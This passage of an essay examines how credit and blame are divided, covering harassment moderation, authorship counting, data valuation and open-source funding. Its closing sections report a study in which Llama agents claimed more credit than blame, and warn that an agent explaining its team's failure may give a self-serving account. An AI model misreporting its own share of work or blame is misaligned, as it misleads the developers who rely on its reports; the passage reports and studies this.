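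In 2021, Facebook staff proposed that if there was evidence that someone had directed a pile-on at a vulnerable person, the company should remove "any content" that formed part of it and give a strike to whoever posted it. Someone who wrote a mild reply without knowing about the campaign could have received a strike. Meta's current rules distinguish more carefully between removing posts and penalizing the people who wrote them. They allow Meta to remove directed mass harassment, but reserve account disabling for members of state-linked or adversarial networks.

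The free-expression objection is that nobody should lose the right to voice an opinion because many others share it. A rule against pile-ons that lets one person say "Terrible idea" but not 500 protects unpopular proposals from criticism, and politicians could use it to silence voters. The Facebook staff recognised that large groups also contact one person as a form of activism. Moderators would also often have to guess at motives. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disagreed about one case in seven. Many of these cases involved trolling or brigading, where users' intentions are hard to read, and almost half involved automated decisions.

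This objection is strong against penalties for mild critics but weaker against limits on how many replies reach a private person. The teacher loses her freedom to speak if she has to leave, while her critics can still oppose the playground on their own pages or write to the council. Politicians should get less protection of this kind, because hearing from many angry voters is part of their job.

A platform could also tell people who are about to reply that hundreds of others already have and that the teacher has asked people to stop. Most would probably decide not to reply. If someone sends her several more messages anyway, a moderator can penalise that person for ignoring the request without holding them responsible for what others wrote.

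## Whether credit should be divided by the same rule as blame

Many small contributions can also add up to something good, and people then disagree about who deserves the credit. They can divide it by the same rules as blame, but a rule that divides credit fairly can be a bad guide to what to do next.

*Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) showed this with a rescue that Philosophy Now retells. A hundred miners are stuck underground, and four people standing on a platform will provide just enough weight to raise the lift and save them. One of the four could instead save ten other people elsewhere by herself, and a fifth person would then take her place on the platform. In a second version, nobody can replace her, but she could save fifty people elsewhere.

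| Case | Her equal share if she joins | Lives she could save alone | Total saved if she joins | Total saved if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth person can replace her | 25 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Nobody can replace her | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If she compares her share with what she could do alone, she makes the wrong choice both times. She should compare the totals. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, an essay defending this approach, gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and both of those judges each made the whole difference between winning and losing, so their contributions add up to three victories when there was only one. This does no harm when each is deciding what to do, but it makes the figures useless for dividing a prize.

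Rewarding past work is a separate task. Once the miners are safe, all four rescuers deserve thanks, even if a fifth person was standing by. That person's availability was a reason for one of the four to go elsewhere, but it doesn't mean any of them did less. So if credit is meant to recognise what somebody did, it makes little sense to discount it for replaceable craftspeople, as Wu and Gerstenberg's participants did.

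*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a strict version of the discount. It would subtract from a mathematician's credit everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the mathematician did it by hand, and leave credit for things like choosing the problem, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. This is a sensible way to decide what mathematicians should work on, but using it to reward them is like telling the rescuers that somebody else could have stood on the platform. The rule can also be hard to apply. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Under Guo's rule, Alpöge's credit would depend on what Claude could have done without him, which nobody can learn from reading the proof.

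### Authorship

Scientists give credit mainly by listing authors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, which sets out rules for medical journals, says authorship brings both credit and accountability. According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, the latest rules bar AI tools from authorship because the tools cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy.

That is a good reason to keep an AI system off the list of authors, but not to hide what it did. Guo suggests that papers disclose the tasks AI tools performed, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof. Many journals already ask for similar statements about each human author, although readers give them much less attention than they give the order of the names.

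Pruschak and Hopp (2022), in *And the credit goes to …*, surveyed 2,222 social scientists and found that author lists often omit people who contributed or include people who did not. The order of names is also a poor guide to blame. Yeager, in *First Author Should Be Responsible for Paper Accuracy*, reports on an analysis of 80 misconduct cases in which first authors were more likely to be at fault. The researchers suggested making first authors responsible for the integrity of the whole paper. This could be a useful duty to assign in advance, but automatically blaming first authors would punish some whose colleagues had deceived them.

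Universities and funders often use author lists to calculate each author's credit for a paper. They may give every author full credit or divide the credit equally. Another method, geometric counting, gives each author twice as much credit as the next one listed. *Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) compares such methods with 46,910 claims by applicants for Canadian doctoral scholarships and postdoctoral fellowships about the percentage of the work they had done on each paper. The table compares the methods for papers with three authors.

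| Method | First author | Second author | Third author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 77% | 41% | 37% |
| Claims rescaled to 100% | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Equal division | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Geometric counting | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Across all papers with several authors, equal division fitted the claims worst, with an average error of 32.5 percentage points, compared with 20.2 for geometric counting. The total of 155% is unsurprising, because the claims come from different papers and from people competing for money. But applicants in every position had the same reason to exaggerate, so exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain why first authors claimed about twice as much as third authors. The claims also measure work, so they may not reflect the contribution of someone whose single remark saved the project.

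### Paying for data and software

The Shapley value can also divide credit for an AI model among the people who supplied its training data. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed valuing each training example by how much the model's test score improves, on average, when the example is added to different subsets of the others. Training a model on every subset would take far too long, so they estimate the average from a sample.

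Suppose Ann and Bob supply identical photos, and either one alone raises a model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, as much as both together. If they split the credit equally, each gets 2 points. If Ann submits her photo twice, each of the three copies gets 4/3 points, so Ann's credit rises to about 2.7 and Bob's falls to about 1.3, although her second copy adds nothing to the model's accuracy. Credit also depends on the test used to measure accuracy. A photo that prevents a rare but dangerous mistake will get almost no credit if the test doesn't include that situation.

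Deep Funding uses models to divide money among the open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe how it works:

1. Human jurors compare projects in pairs and say how many times more valuable one is than the other.
2. AI models and traders predict the jurors' judgments, including those about projects the jurors haven't compared.
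3. The predictions produce weights that add up to 1, and each project receives money in proportion to its weight.
4. Each project keeps a share that reflects its originality and passes the rest to the software it depends on.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a round with $350,000 to distribute. A project with a weight of 0.1 and an originality score of 80% would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000.

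The trial run showed how fragile the jurors' judgments were. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences. Their median answer was that one project was worth five times as much as the other, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as the tool Remix, and Solidity ended up with about a quarter of the funding. The app didn't show jurors the effect of their answers, so this juror may not have intended that result.

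Niemerg's new app shows each project's maintainers AI-suggested weights for the software it depends on and asks them to correct mistakes. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, explains that he relied most on these suggestions to predict the jurors' answers, because most jurors would probably change only a few. A model could therefore predict the jury well only because another model had influenced the jurors. Gasquez, in notes also called *Deep Funding*, lists among the programme's open problems that it has no process for checking the final weights.

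The programme may also miss people who do maintenance work. The organisers excluded newly proposed projects that had not changed in three months, which could rule out finished software that others still rely on. In another entry in the same forum thread, Anas found a slight negative correlation (−0.13) between a project's importance in the dependency network and the jurors' weights. The correlation is too weak to show that jurors penalised important projects, but they don't seem to have rewarded them either. Passing money on to dependencies may partly correct this.

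Counting activity has a similar weakness, since a fix that prevents an attack may be one small change. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) found that public funding increased activity in open-source projects, but acknowledged that general measures of activity can hide the difference between security work and clearing a backlog.

### Credit for preventing harm

Suppose that on another night the courier keeps to the speed limit, the van owner parks legally and the cyclist uses lights. Either the legal speed or the clear view alone would have prevented a collision, so the safe outcome is overdetermined and nobody gets credit under the but-for test. The other two measures give everyone some credit.

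| Contributor | Shapley value, collision | Shapley value, safe night | Degree of responsibility, collision | Degree of responsibility, safe night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Van owner | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cyclist | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value gives each contributor the same share of credit for preventing the collision as of blame for causing it. The courier's degree of responsibility, by contrast, is lower for preventing the collision, because the clear view would also have prevented it. But hardly anyone would give the courier the two thirds of the praise for a safe night that the Shapley value assigns him, because he only did what he owed other road users. Credit can justifiably differ from blame here, since keeping a duty usually deserves little praise even though breaking it deserves blame.

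This is not a reason to leave maintainers unpaid. A volunteer who keeps a cryptography library secure has no obligation to do that work, and if it succeeds, there may be no event for jurors to remember. A funder can consider what would probably have gone wrong without the volunteer and pay for the work even if nobody thinks to praise it.

### People's claims about their own share

Deep Funding's organisers added their own project to the list of projects eligible for funding. Niemerg recommends that every project supply a juror before it can be paid, because maintainers know their own work best. But maintainers also have an interest in overrating their work, and people tend to overestimate their own share even when they have nothing to gain.

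*Many hands make overlooked work*, by Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, reports that the percentages of the work group members claim tend to add up to more than 100%, and that the excess grows with group size. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) describes their experiment, which randomly assigned 339 museum visitors to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip as often as possible for a minute while a counter recorded the squeezes. The members' claims totalled 104% in teams of three and nearly 114% in teams of six. The average excess per person also rose, from about 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points, so the larger total was not due only to having more people who could exaggerate.

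Zimmerman and Kaiserman would not object to responsibility adding up to more than 100%, but the visitors were estimating their shares of a definite number of squeezes, so some of them must have been wrong. The researchers' explanation is that people notice and remember their own work more easily than other people's, and in larger groups there is more of other people's work to overlook. Vanity is less likely to be the cause, since few people care much how well they squeeze a handgrip. Schroeder also cites an older study by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly in which married people overestimated their part in starting arguments and making a mess, as well as in doing housework.

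People claimed less credit when they first considered what the others had done. When a user asks whose name should come first on a joint paper, a chatbot could therefore ask them to describe their co-author's work before their own. This may not reduce resentment, however. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people who believed they had contributed a lot became more aware of how much they had done when they thought about others' work.

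### A model's claims about its own share

Okada and colleagues tested whether AI agents favour themselves when they divide credit and blame with a partner. They used 800 agents, all running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made some more willing to take risks than others. In each round, both agents in a pair chose one of nine locations to look for food. Later locations offered more food but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and split the gain or loss equally. Each agent then stated its own share of the credit or blame, from 0 to 1. In an earlier study, 764 people had played the same game.

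On average, people claimed 0.081 more in credit after finding food than they accepted in blame after a capture. The gap for agents was only 0.031. The averages look different when calculated separately for the partner who made the safer choice and the partner who made the riskier one.

| Partner | Credit, people | Blame, people | Credit, agents | Blame, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer choice | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
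| Riskier choice | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Total | 1.13 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

The difference between the partners' choices affected the blame people accepted more than the credit they claimed, while agents showed the reverse. For each location by which their choice was riskier than their partner's, people claimed 0.042 more credit and accepted 0.066 more blame, while agents claimed 0.049 more credit and accepted 0.036 more blame.

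People are partly justified in giving the difference between the partners' choices more weight after a capture than after an escape. The riskier choice made capture more likely, so the partner who made it should take more of the blame. Credit is less one-sided, because the riskier choice increased the amount of food while the safer one improved the chance of getting away with it.

The totals are harder to defend. They are approximate because they combine averages across players, but two partners dividing one outcome can't deserve 113% of the credit and only 92% of the blame. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence for blame than for praise, since mistaken blame hurts someone who may have done nothing wrong. But people who apply that standard only to themselves shift the blame to their partners. When credit brings money or a job, giving it to the wrong person also takes something from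 somebody else, so credit needs good evidence too.

The agents chose the middle of the scale in 74% of rounds, and two partners who always say "half" will always total 100%, so the agents' smaller gap doesn't show that they were fairer. Agents that made the riskier choice also claimed noticeably more credit than they accepted blame, although it is hardest to excuse oneself in that position. Okada and colleagues tested only one model, so others may behave differently.

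A developer who asks an agent why its team failed should therefore treat the answer as possibly biased, because the agent has a stake in it. A better option is to give the full log to a model that took no part, preferably one from another company. The developer can also ask every agent for its own share of the blame and check whether the total is far from 100%, though a total of exactly 100% may mean only that the agents avoided the question.

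An agent that readily accepts blame may not behave any better afterwards. People in the game who gave more weight to their partner's preferences also tended to be less biased in claiming credit and blame. But among the agents, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were.

Users may also ask a chatbot how much of a joint report it wrote. The chatbot usually can't see work the user did elsewhere, such as reading, interviews and discarded drafts, so it has no sound basis for a percentage. It can instead list what it did, such as drafting two sections and correcting a calculation, and let the user add the rest.
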